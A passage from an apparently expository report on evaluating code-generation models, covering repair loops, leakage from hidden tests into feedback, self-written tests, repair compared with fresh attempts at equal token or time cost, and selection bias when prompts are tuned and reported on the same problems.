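| Round down | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Python's `round` | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Round halves up | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Round up | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Python's `round` takes an exact half to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2. A model that switches to `round` passes the first test, but if the hidden tests require 3 for `[2, 3]`, the code fails again and the next error message shows the expected value. The third list then distinguishes between the two remaining rules. Over several rounds, this can look like persistent debugging, although the model is receiving the specification one test at a time.

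An evaluator can check for this by adding the missing rule to the description and repeating the first attempt. If the model now succeeds, the missing rule caused the original failure. If it still rounds down, it has made a programming error.

Feedback based on the solution can supply much more than a missing rule. In *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), Han, Hwang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each failed program with the reference solution and comment on it as an expert would, without giving away the code. Over ten rounds, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went from 35.2% to 83.1% on a set of 1,140 Python problems, while GPT-4 scored 46.0% on its first attempt. The researchers point out that weaker models with enough feedback can outperform the best models without it. This is useful to someone who has an expert at hand, but it doesn't mean that the smaller model programs better, since GPT-4 reached 92.5% with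 the same kind of feedback.

### Why a loop that checks the hidden tests doesn't measure pass@1

Some repair loops run the hidden tests after every round and stop at the first success. Their scores aren't comparable to pass@1 because the model gets several attempts and a perfect check determines when to stop. These scores can be higher than pass@1 even if earlier failures don't help the model, because a new attempt sometimes succeeds by chance and the loop never discards a correct program.

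*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) reports its score as Pass@1, although its system generated up to five programs per problem, stopping when one passed all the tests. On 31 HumanEval problems, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B went from 61% to 87%, or from 19 problems to 27. The paper calls this verification-based self-correction and compares it with a single-attempt baseline. But in the method as described, the tests only determine when the system stops, so a fairer comparison would be with the baseline's pass@5. The eight extra problems solved may be due only to the extra attempts.

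Arimbur's "cumulative pass@1" combines the benefit of extra attempts with the benefit of information about the answer, because the error messages come from the hidden tests.

The same problem can arise when the feedback comes from something other than a test. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes a study of code security in which the program that detected weaknesses both wrote the feedback and scored the result. Part of the improvement may have come from changes that satisfied that program's rules without making the code more secure.

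A system with a repair loop can still have a true pass@1 if the model submits a single program and the hidden tests check it only once. If the loop uses the hidden tests during repair, a label such as "solved within five attempts, with error messages from the hidden tests" is accurate.

### Tests in the prompt or tests in the feedback

An evaluator can also put the information from an error message in the first prompt. Kiecker and colleagues compared two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter, a tool that writes and repairs code, on MBPP. The original version's first prompt contains all the tests that the code has to pass. The researchers removed these tests from the prompt in the second version, so the model got information about them only from the results of its failed attempts.

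When the first prompt included the tests, the first repair step raised the share of completed tasks by 4.6% in relative terms, averaged over three models. When the prompt left them out, the first step raised that share by 871%. An 871% increase multiplies a score by about 9.7, so at least one model must have started at roughly 10% or lower. From the third step on, scores with both prompts improved by less than 3% per step.

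Function names probably explain much of the low start, as in the MBPP experiments by Adnan, Xu and Kuhn. A model without the tests can get the name from its first error message, while a model with the tests already has it.

Better prompts and repair rounds can therefore largely replace each other, and their gains don't simply add up. Suppose, with invented starting scores, that a model scores 9% when the prompt has no tests and 85% when it includes them. With the average increases that Kiecker and colleagues found, one repair step would raise these scores to about 87% and 89%. Adding the tests alone would add 76 points, and a repair step alone would add 78. Together they would add 80 points, far less than the sum of 154.

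To find the elicitation gap for a combination of prompt and repair loop, an evaluator has to run that combination.

### Tests the model writes itself

Many programming tasks lack reliable tests, so a realistic repair loop may have to depend on tests the model writes. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests for each problem and then repair any program that failed at least one. The table gives scores on HumanEval+ after two repair rounds. The results with the benchmark's own tests come from a preprint of the study, which has the same first-attempt scores.

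| Model | First attempt | Benchmark's tests, pass or fail | Benchmark's tests, details | Own tests, pass or fail | Own tests, details | Own inputs, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 90.2% | 92.1% | 86.6% | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 92.7% | 94.5% | 86.6% | 79.3% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.1% | 81.7% | 69.5% | 67.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 82.9% | 84.1% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 82.3% |

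Detailed feedback includes the input, the expected output and what the program returned. These details helped every model when they came from the benchmark's tests. When they came from the models' own tests, every score was lower than with simple pass-or-fail feedback, which already left every model below its first attempt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 5.5 points with detailed feedback from the benchmark's tests and lost 9.7 with detailed feedback from its own.

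The paper uses a function that shifts the digits of a number to the right to show how a wrong test misleads a model. If the shift is greater than the number of digits, the function should return the digits in reverse order. For the number 12345 and a shift of 6, the program correctly returned `54321`, but the model's test listed `51234` as the expected output. A model that changes the program to pass this test will break correct behaviour. The program does have a bug, because it also reverses the digits when the shift is exactly 5, but none of the three tests shown uses that input.

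Models are better at writing valid test inputs than at working out the correct outputs. On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were correct. But a single wrong expected output is enough to reject a correct program, and only 59.1% of GPT-4o's sets of tests had none. For the other three models, the figure was between 44.5% and 56.7%.

Such tests help more when more of the programs are wrong. On easy LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-4o's tests rejected 65.4% of its programs, but about seven in eight of the rejected programs were correct, and pass-or-fail feedback hardly changed its score. On medium problems, its tests rejected 92.6% of its programs, and about seven in ten of those were wrong. Pass-or-fail feedback raised its score on these problems from 33.1% to 40.0% after two rounds. The other models gained much less on medium problems.

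Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried feedback that leaves out the expected output. The model receives a record of how the variables changed while its program ran on one of its own inputs, and it has to decide whether the program behaved correctly. In the shift example, it would see the digits being reversed without also seeing a wrong expected output. Averaged over three benchmarks, this worked better than judging the final output for all four models. But compared with no debugging, two models gained 1.6 and 0.9 points after two rounds, and the other two lost less than a point. Tracing helped mainly by avoiding most of the damage from wrong tests.

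According to Chen, Tao and colleagues, the early repair method Reflexion takes its feedback from the model's own tests but uses the hidden tests to decide whether a program needs repair. This ensures that no correct program is changed because the model wrote a mistaken test, but a real user wouldn't have hidden tests to rely on.

Tests that a model writes for itself can also produce false positives, in which a wrong program passes and so never reaches the repair step. *Beyond Passing Tests* gives a false-positive rate of 16.3% for Reflexion's own tests on MBPP.

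### Correction without outside feedback

With no tests to run, a model must judge for itself whether the code is wrong and where the mistake is. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites a survey that found self-correction works mainly with reliable outside feedback, and that many positive reports relied on unfair evaluations.

Rakasi and colleagues tested whether a model's internal uncertainty could replace tests. They trained a small classifier to estimate uncertainty from the model's internal activity. When the estimate was above a threshold, the system generated new programs until the estimate fell below it, again with a limit of five attempts. This lowered the score in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The losses on HumanEval were only one to three problems out of 31, but two of the three models also lost between 3 and 4 points on 155 problems from a harder benchmark, while the weakest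 gained 5.8.

The estimates were only weakly related to correctness, so the system often replaced a correct program with a wrong one. All three models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model might judge its own code better.

In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025), o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, revised its reasoning on 26 tasks it had failed. It solved one without hints and another with hints about the type of flaw. The study calls self-correction effective, mainly because ratings of the written reasoning improved, but two solved tasks are weak evidence of better code. A reasoning model probably checks its work before it answers, so a second review may find little new.

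Training may change this. *ReflexiCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach the model to review and correct its own code without running tests when it answers. Any improvement in the trained model wouldn't show that the original model could do the same with a better prompt.

### Whether coding agents catch their own bugs

In real software projects, a change can pass all existing tests and still introduce a bug that nobody notices for months. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (November 2026), Patel, Liao and colleagues tested whether agents avoid such bugs. They collected 212 pairs of changes from 35 open-source projects, in which the second change fixed a bug that the first had introduced. They gave the agent the original task and the code from before the first change, then checked its work with the tests for the original task and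 later tests for the bug.

A contributor to the testing tool pytest once changed how it detects virtual environments, the separate folders where Python projects keep their packages. The new code looked for a standard marker file. It passed review, but 23 days later it emerged that environments made with the package manager conda don't contain that file, so pytest was running test files from installed packages.

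Across 11 models, the agents completed the original task 60.7% of the time on average, but completed it and also avoided the later bug only 14.8% of the time. This combined rate was 12.5% for bugs that silently give a wrong result and 18.5% for bugs that cause an error message.

Patel and colleagues tried two ways to improve these results for three models. In one, the prompt told the agent to take extra care and look for edge cases that the description might not cover. In the other, the agent reviewed and repaired its finished work with its harness's built-in review command. The baseline rows show the results without either.

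| Model | Setting | Original task completed | Later tests passed, average | Task completed and bug avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Baseline | 84.4% | 24.0% | 18.4% |
| | Extra-care prompt | 82.5% | 39.8% | 31.6% |
| | Self-review | 69.8% | 34.1% | 24.1% |
| | Both | 70.3% | 44.9% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Baseline | 77.8% | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| | Extra-care prompt | 75.5% | 44.0% | 32.5% |
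| | Self-review | 68.4% | 46.4% | 35.8% |
| | Both | 64.6% | 53.0% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Baseline | 59.9% | 28.8% | 17.0% |
| | Extra-care prompt | 44.8% | 31.9% | 13.7% |
| | Self-review | 57.1% | 30.5% | 18.4% |
| | Both | 42.5% | 32.8% | 14.2% |

Every intervention helped the agents avoid more bugs but lowered the share of original tasks they completed. The extra-care prompt was clearly worthwhile for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 28 more tasks without the bug and only four fewer overall. Sonnet 5 completed 32 fewer tasks overall with the same prompt, so its combined result got worse. The paper's introduction lists an 11.32-point gain for Opus 5 from the extra-care prompt, but the detailed results show that this gain came from self-review and that the prompt's gain was 8.02 points.

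A more careful agent can fail the original task, as happened in an example from the networking library aiohttp. At baseline, Opus 5 completed the task but introduced the bug. With the extra-care prompt, it anticipated the later fix but also made extra clean-up changes that broke tests for the original task. The combined score doesn't penalise unnecessary defensive code that passes the tests, so these numbers may understate the downsides of extra care.

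The extra-care prompt was the same for every task and contained no information about any particular bug, so GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement is good evidence that its baseline score understated its ability.

The agents did far better when someone described the bug. In a separate test, five models received the buggy code and a description of the bug, and they fixed 91.2% of the bugs on average. Without a description, the same models completed the original task and avoided the bug 19.9% of the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the original task was often harder than the fix. But the difference is large enough to suggest that the agents could usually write the fix and mostly failed to notice that they needed one. A benchmark that starts with a bug report can't measure whether agents notice bugs on their own.

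### Choosing feedback for a question about real use

The right feedback for an evaluation is whatever the person using the model would have.

| Question about real use | Feedback during the loop |
|---|---|
| Is the first answer correct for someone who can't test it? | None |
| How well does an agent check its work before handing it over? | Its own review and its own tests |
| How much do a few examples from the user help? | The public example tests |
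| How often can a user who can recognise working code get it within five tries? | Pass or fail from the hidden tests |
| How well does a model work in a project with a thorough set of tests? | Full error messages from those tests |
| How well can a model follow an expert's advice? | Comments from a reviewer who has the solution |

For the first three questions, the hidden tests should check only the final program. The fifth question provides the best argument for full error messages, because some programmers write the tests before the code and treat them as the specification. In such a project, it is normal to learn from a failed test that 3.5 should become 4. The final score then needs separate tests, since a program could pass the visible ones by returning 4 for `[3, 4]` without calculating an average.

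## Repair rounds against fresh attempts at equal cost

A repair loop gives a model extra attempts as well as feedback, so measuring what the feedback adds requires comparing the loop with fresh attempts of equal total cost. In each fresh attempt, the model receives only the original prompt, with no information about its earlier failures.

Whether repair appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on MBPP+, a version of MBPP with more tests. The model solved 56.6% of the problems with one attempt and 68.8% after up to eight repair rounds, a gain of 12.2 points. With up to eight fresh attempts instead, it solved 74.9%, which is 6.1 points more than with repair.

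### Attempts, tokens, money and time

"Equal cost" can mean several things. Suppose a task prompt has 300 tokens and a program has 200, so a fresh attempt uses 500 tokens. The prompt for a repair round also contains the failed program and a 100-token error message, so the round uses 800 tokens. Also suppose that output tokens cost three times as much as input tokens and that the model takes four seconds to write a program. The table shows how many fresh attempts equal a first attempt plus four repair rounds under each meaning.

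| What is held equal | Cost of the repair loop | Fresh attempts at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens | 3,700 | 7 |
| Money | The price of 5,700 input tokens | 6 |
| Time, with ten copies of the model running at once | 20 seconds | 50 |

Comparing the two methods at an equal number of attempts favours repair, especially if the model writes a long explanation before each new version, because that extra text isn't counted. Fresh attempts have the advantage when the limit is elapsed time, since they can run in parallel, while a repair can't start until the previous version has failed.

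On larger tasks, repair can do better than fresh attempts when cost is measured in tokens or money, because an agent that starts again on a software project has to find and read the relevant files a second time. *Cost-effective Agent Test-Time Scaling* describes the same problem in search agents, where parallel runs raise the cost by repeating tool calls, and it therefore combines tokens and tool calls in one measure. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that tools also weaken the link between tokens and time. An agent may write very little and still spend an hour waiting for tests.

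Whether repair beats fresh attempts can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens or time. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave contest problems to a 36-billion-parameter model that checks and refines its own programs. Successive refinement scored higher than parallel generation at every token budget, but parallel generation finished sooner. The researchers had trained the model to refine its work, so the token result may not hold for models without that training.

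### Self-repair against independent samples

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, made an early comparison at equal budgets, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. They counted programs. If a model writes n initial programs and then r repairs of each, the total is

$$k = n + nr$$

and the control is the same model's pass@k. Both methods ran at temperature 0.8 and had access to all the tests. The problems came from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder collection of programming puzzles, from which the researchers drew 300.

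Whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how the budget was split between initial programs and repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, its pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times its pass@20, but with two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it was 0.97 times its pass@22. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a varied set of initial programs is more likely to include one that is close enough to fix.

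GPT-4's best result on APPS was 8% above the control in relative terms, which would raise a control score of 50% to 54%. GPT-3.5 gained marginally, and only with the largest numbers of initial programs. The gains are limited partly because a stronger model or an easier problem makes both repair and a fresh attempt more likely to succeed.

Counting programs leaves out the explanations the model also has to write, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis by counting tokens. The broad pattern held, but repair helped somewhat less when the model worked through one program at a time, as a person using a chatbot would.

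Better feedback made a much larger difference. When GPT-4 explained the errors in GPT-3.5's programs, the pass rate of GPT-3.5's repairs on APPS rose from 4.7% to 11.5%, and repair now beat fresh attempts. The researchers also recruited 16 people, nearly all graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's incorrect programs. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants.

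These results show that the weakness is in diagnosis, but not that assisted repair is cheaper. Comparing equal numbers of programs ignores GPT-4's higher price, and the researchers didn't record how long the participants spent.

### Exploiting and exploring

Olausson and colleagues fixed the split between first programs and repairs in advance. In the 2024 paper *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, Tang, Hu and colleagues instead choose between a fresh attempt and a repair before every call to the model. They treat this as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that looks best so far (exploiting) and others that might turn out better (exploring). Each program is a machine, and each play is a request to repair it. A fresh attempt counts as repairing an empty program.

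Their method, REx, keeps an estimate of how likely the next repair of each program is to succeed. For a program that passes a share h of the tests and has already had N failed repairs, the average estimate is

$$\frac{1 + Ch}{2 + C + N}$$

where C sets how much weight the passed tests get. (The paper prints 2C in the denominator, but the distribution it defines gives C.)

With C = 10, a program that passes 80% of the tests starts with an estimate of 0.75, and one that passes 60% starts with 0.58. After six failed repairs, the first program's estimate drops to 0.50, so the second now has the higher estimate. The empty program has no test results, and its estimate is 1/(2 + N), which starts at 0.50 and falls with each failed fresh attempt. REx draws a random value from the distribution around each estimate and repairs the program with the highest draw, so even programs with low estimates have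 some chance of selection.

On the hardest APPS problems, REx needed about half as many calls as the best earlier method to reach the same score. It saved no calls on the introductory problems, and with a large budget it solved only modestly more problems than the other methods. The main competing methods also repaired programs, using simpler rules, so the experiment is evidence that it helps to choose well between repairing and restarting, but not that repair beats fresh attempts.

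REx relies on test results to identify promising programs. *SELF-REDRAFT* (2025) removed the tests and had models choose whether to refine a program or start again. Most models gave poor advice about when to change the approach. More recent search methods keep the tests and add other information. *Make Every Expansion Count* (2026) describes one that adjusts its choices to the remaining budget and introduces another that learns from the content of proposed edits which to try first.

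### Arimbur's comparison with five fresh attempts

Arimbur also compared the full repair loop with five fresh attempts (pass@5) on HumanEval for four of the seven models. The last column is an estimate based on Arimbur's figures.

| Model | Repair | Fresh attempts (pass@5) | Tokens, repair | Tokens, all five fresh attempts | Tokens, fresh attempts that stop at a success (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
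| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 101,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 78,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 101,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 66,000 |

Repair used fewer tokens every time, and Arimbur concludes that it is always more token-efficient. But the repair loop stopped as soon as a program passed, while the control made all five attempts at every problem, even those it solved on the first. For Llama 3.3 70B, that meant 236 attempts with repair and 820 without. Attempts in the repair loop averaged about 475 tokens each, compared with 282 for fresh attempts.

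The estimate shows what might have happened if the control had also stopped at the first success. It assumes that the first fresh attempt solves as many problems as the first attempt in the repair loop did, and that every later success comes on the fifth try. It also assumes that all fresh attempts are equally long, although those on hard problems are probably longer. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the token advantage would disappear or reverse for all four models.

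Repair solved five fewer problems than fresh attempts with the 8B model, four more with the 70B model and six more with Scout. These scores are uncertain, because two runs of the 70B model with the same minimal repair prompt differed by five problems.

Temperature is another confound, as Arimbur acknowledges, because repair ran at temperature 0 and the fresh attempts at 0.8. Temperature 0 can leave repair stuck on the same faulty program, while 0.8 may make each fresh attempt less likely to work. The comparison can't separate either effect from the value of the error messages.

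A controlled experiment would start both methods from the same failed programs and use the same temperature, tests, stopping rule and budget for every retry. Only the text the model receives after a failure would differ.

### A comparison with a placebo

Verma's experiment comes close to this design. Three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder made one greedy attempt at each of the 378 MBPP+ problems, followed by up to eight retries at temperature 0.8. Every condition stopped at the first success. In the placebo condition, the model saw its failed program and was told only that it was wrong. The table gives the share of problems solved, with output tokens in brackets.

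| What the model receives after a failure | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original prompt only | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Its program and a notice that it is wrong | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Its program and the test results | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

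Feedback with test results did not beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin at any model size, even though it had the advantage of including inputs and expected outputs from the tests used for scoring. The two smaller models did worse when shown their failed program, and the 7B model did about equally well in all four conditions.

Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, a tendency to stay close to the first program. When the models saw their own code, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Adding two solved examples from other tasks made no significant difference, so longer prompts alone don't seem to be the cause.

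The conditions were matched on number of attempts, not tokens. Fresh attempts used the fewest tokens at every size, so an equal token limit would only have helped them. The paper's headline 2.5- to 5.5-fold reduction in tokens comes from comparing fresh attempts with repair that includes a written diagnosis. Repair using plain test results took only 1.1 to 2 times as many output tokens as fresh attempts.

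These results are weak evidence about current frontier models. The models tested were small and wrote short functions, and the harm from seeing a failed program shrank from about 6 points at 1.5B to a non-significant 2 points at 7B. A better model's failed program is also usually a better starting point. Still, the results show that without a comparison to fresh attempts, it is easy to mistake gains from retrying for gains from feedback.

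### Simple retries against elaborate agents

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) raised similar doubts about the agents that led the HumanEval rankings, comparing three of them with very simple baselines. "Retry" sends GPT-4 the same prompt up to five times at temperature 0, which can work because the service's output still varies slightly. "Warming" does the same but raises the temperature in steps to 0.5. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure.

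The baselines stopped when a program passed the example tests in the problem description, and the hidden tests then checked that program. The researchers ran each method five times. The table gives the average accuracy and the average cost of all 164 problems at April 2024 prices.

| Method | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry, GPT-4 | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming, GPT-4 | 93.2% | $2.45 |
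| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| LDB, a debugging agent, GPT-4 | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| Reflexion, GPT-4 | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| Language Agent Tree Search, GPT-4 | 88.0% | $134.50 |
| Language Agent Tree Search, GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | $9.49 |

Kapoor and colleagues plotted each method's accuracy against its cost. Warming scores 5 points higher than the tree search with GPT-4, at about a fiftieth of the cost. LDB matches warming's accuracy but costs 2.6 times as much. These results are not evidence that planning, reflection or debugging caused the high scores on HumanEval. Kapoor and colleagues left open whether those techniques help on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

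The last row also casts doubt on the high value that Davidson and colleagues placed on the tree search, which had lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 in the results they used. In this row, GPT-3.5 with the search scored 9 points below a single attempt by GPT-4 and cost nearly five times as much. The two sets of results used different model versions, but GPT-4 also scored higher when Kapoor and colleagues repeated the test with versions from June 2023.

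Money is the right measure for a company choosing a product, but Kapoor and colleagues advise against using it for scientific comparisons of models because prices fall and some developers benefit from their size. Papers can serve both purposes by reporting input and output tokens separately, which lets readers calculate the cost at current prices.

### Scores as a function of token budget

A comparison at one budget shows only which method does better at that budget. Olausson and colleagues found that repair added little or nothing at small budgets and somewhat more at large ones, so a test that allows five programs could favour a different method from a test that allows fifty.

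With agents, the budget can matter far more. In the AISI study *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran frontier models on seven benchmarks with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. When an agent's history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. On AISI's own cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

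AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on cyber tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. Each doubling added about the same number of points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens raised success about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million, but took 25 times as many additional tokens.

The token budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. AISI measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For current frontier models, that length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

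More tokens don't always help. Every model levelled off within the usual budget on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and a larger budget barely helped Claude Code in METR's test. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds a plateau in every period of model releases, although the useful budget has grown over time. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the test protocol can also cause a plateau, through time limits, caps on the number of steps or poor handling of long histories.

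When a score rises with more tokens, it should be compared with fresh attempts on the same token budget, as with a repair loop, because extra tokens give a model more chances to answer correctly. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in one condition told them whether each answer was correct. Repeated submissions improved results on every benchmark. They also compared one long run with several shorter ones at the same total budget. Splitting the budget worked best on question-and-answer benchmarks and worst on tasks such as software repair, where an agent builds up work in a persistent environment and loses it by starting over.

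*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares four agent systems with repeated sampling at every budget from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures progress in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. When one group has ten times as many independent samples as another, the best sample overall is ten times as likely to come from the larger group, so repeated sampling gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens. All four agents kept improving as their budgets grew, but the slopes of their curves peaked and then fell. An agent that gains fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase is getting less from its extra tokens than repeated sampling would.

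That reference depends on being able to recognise the best sample. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten models on general agent tasks and found that parallel attempts often produced a correct answer that the model then failed to choose, while performance plateaued in longer single runs. Fresh attempts are therefore most useful when tests can identify a correct answer.

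A company that will use at most 1 million tokens per task needs only one score, measured at that budget. To claim that a model can't do something, an evaluator needs scores across a range of budgets, up to the largest that a relevant user could afford. If the score is still rising at the largest budget tested, it is only a lower bound on the model's ability.

Measuring the whole curve is expensive. A single run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation with five runs on each of 107 tasks, which could use up to 27 billion tokens per model. The paper found that 20 runs stopped at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, but short runs were less useful for predicting which new tasks a model would solve at the full budget.

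## Choosing prompts on one set of problems and reporting on another

The elicitation gap depends on the highest score among a set of protocols, and the highest of several uncertain scores is usually too high. Every score depends partly on luck, because the same prompt would have scored slightly higher or lower on a different sample of similar problems. The prompt with the best score therefore tends to be one that had good luck, which statisticians call the winner's curse. The usual protection is to choose the prompt on some problems and report its score on others.

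### Twenty equally good prompts

Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80%, meaning that with any of them a model would solve 80% of an endless supply of similar problems. An evaluator tries all 20 on HumanEval's 164 problems. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured score and the true accuracy, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{164}} \approx 0.031$$

or 3.1 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean, so the best prompt should score about 85.8%. The evaluator would report a gain of 5.8 points from a prompt that is no better than the other 19.

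In practice the errors aren't independent, because every prompt is tested on the same problems. If the 164 problems are unusually hard, all 20 scores drop together, which gives no prompt an advantage. If r is the correlation between the errors of any two prompts, the expected inflation is 5.8 points multiplied by √(1 − r).

An evaluator can estimate r from the results. For two prompts with the same accuracy p, r equals 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)), where d is the share of problems that the model solves with exactly one of the two prompts.

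| Problems that only one of two prompts solves | Correlation r | Expected inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 0 | 5.8 points |
| 16% | 0.5 | 4.1 points |
| 8% | 0.75 | 2.9 points |
| 3.2% | 0.9 | 1.8 points |

The inflation is also smaller when some prompts really are better than others. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives a formula for this case. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.1 points and the errors are independent, the winning prompt should score about 8.2 points above the average prompt, and half of that lead reflects higher true accuracy.

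### Inflation in real experiments

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' queries and solving school mathematics problems. In each of up to 20 rounds, the model proposed four rewrites, and the program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of examples. They then tested the final instruction on 600 examples that weren't used for selection. With 16 selection examples, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those examples than on the other 600. With 256 selection examples, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

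GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, had the same problem. Hu and Tang restarted it from the best program it had already found and gave it 16 validation examples. Its validation scores implied a further gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the gains on the 600 held-out examples were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

For coding, the evidence comes from automatic tuning of harnesses. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for tuning, 10 for choosing among the resulting harnesses and 34 for the final test. Averaged over three models, the final score was 63.2% with both the original harness and the tuned one. A test with 34 tasks could easily miss a real gain of two or three points, but it rules out a large one.

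*Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared gains on tuning tasks with gains on held-out tasks, on benchmarks including SWE-bench Verified. Excluding results from a simulated household benchmark, the held-out gain was smaller than the tuning gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8.

Leaderboards have the same bias, because they select the best of many models. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified in which two of the 173 entries tied for first at 79.2%, far below today's best score. They estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' score. That is slightly more than the median gain of 0.8 points across the 13 times the top score rose during 2025.

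### How stable prompt rankings are

If luck decides which prompt scores highest, a new sample of problems should often produce a different winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Du, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 prompts, three open models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and two benchmarks, GSM8K and MMLU (a multiple-choice test of many subjects). It ranked the prompts on each of five random subsets of questions.

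Even with 200 questions per subset, three to five different prompts ranked first across the five subsets, depending on the model and benchmark. The full rankings agreed more closely, with average correlations of 0.60 to 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Du and colleagues describe the rankings as more stable on MMLU than on GSM8K, but their results show this only for the Qwen model.

They also tried a more cautious rule, which picks the prompt with the highest average score minus one standard error. Compared with picking the highest average, it did better in 6 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and subset size, worse in 4, and equally well in 8.

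Rankings were unstable mostly among prompts of similar quality, and weak prompts consistently ranked low. A user who picks the wrong one of several good prompts therefore loses little. The harm comes from reporting the top prompt's score, which luck has inflated, or from concluding that its wording is better. Du and colleagues didn't test programming, where the correlations could be different.

### A three-way split of HumanEval

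The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls tuning on the same problems used for the reported score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing a benchmark into three sets with no problems in common. The table shows the suggested set sizes applied to HumanEval.

| Set | Suggested size | HumanEval problems | Use |
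|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 problems | 2 to 5 | Trying things out by hand and reading replies |
| Tuning | 70–80% | 115 to 131 | Comparing prompts and other settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% | 33 to 49 | The reported score, after all tuning ends |

An evaluator could use 4 problems to explore, 119 to tune and 41 to report. The evaluator tests all 20 prompts on the 119 tuning problems, then tests only the best prompt and the baseline on the 41. The best prompt's luck on the tuning problems doesn't carry over, so its score on the 41 is right on average.

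But that score is very imprecise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 7.0 points with 33 problems and 5.7 points with 49. The set is almost useless for a strong model, because Claude Opus 5 fails only about eight problems on all of HumanEval+, and a random sample of 41 problems would include about two of those.

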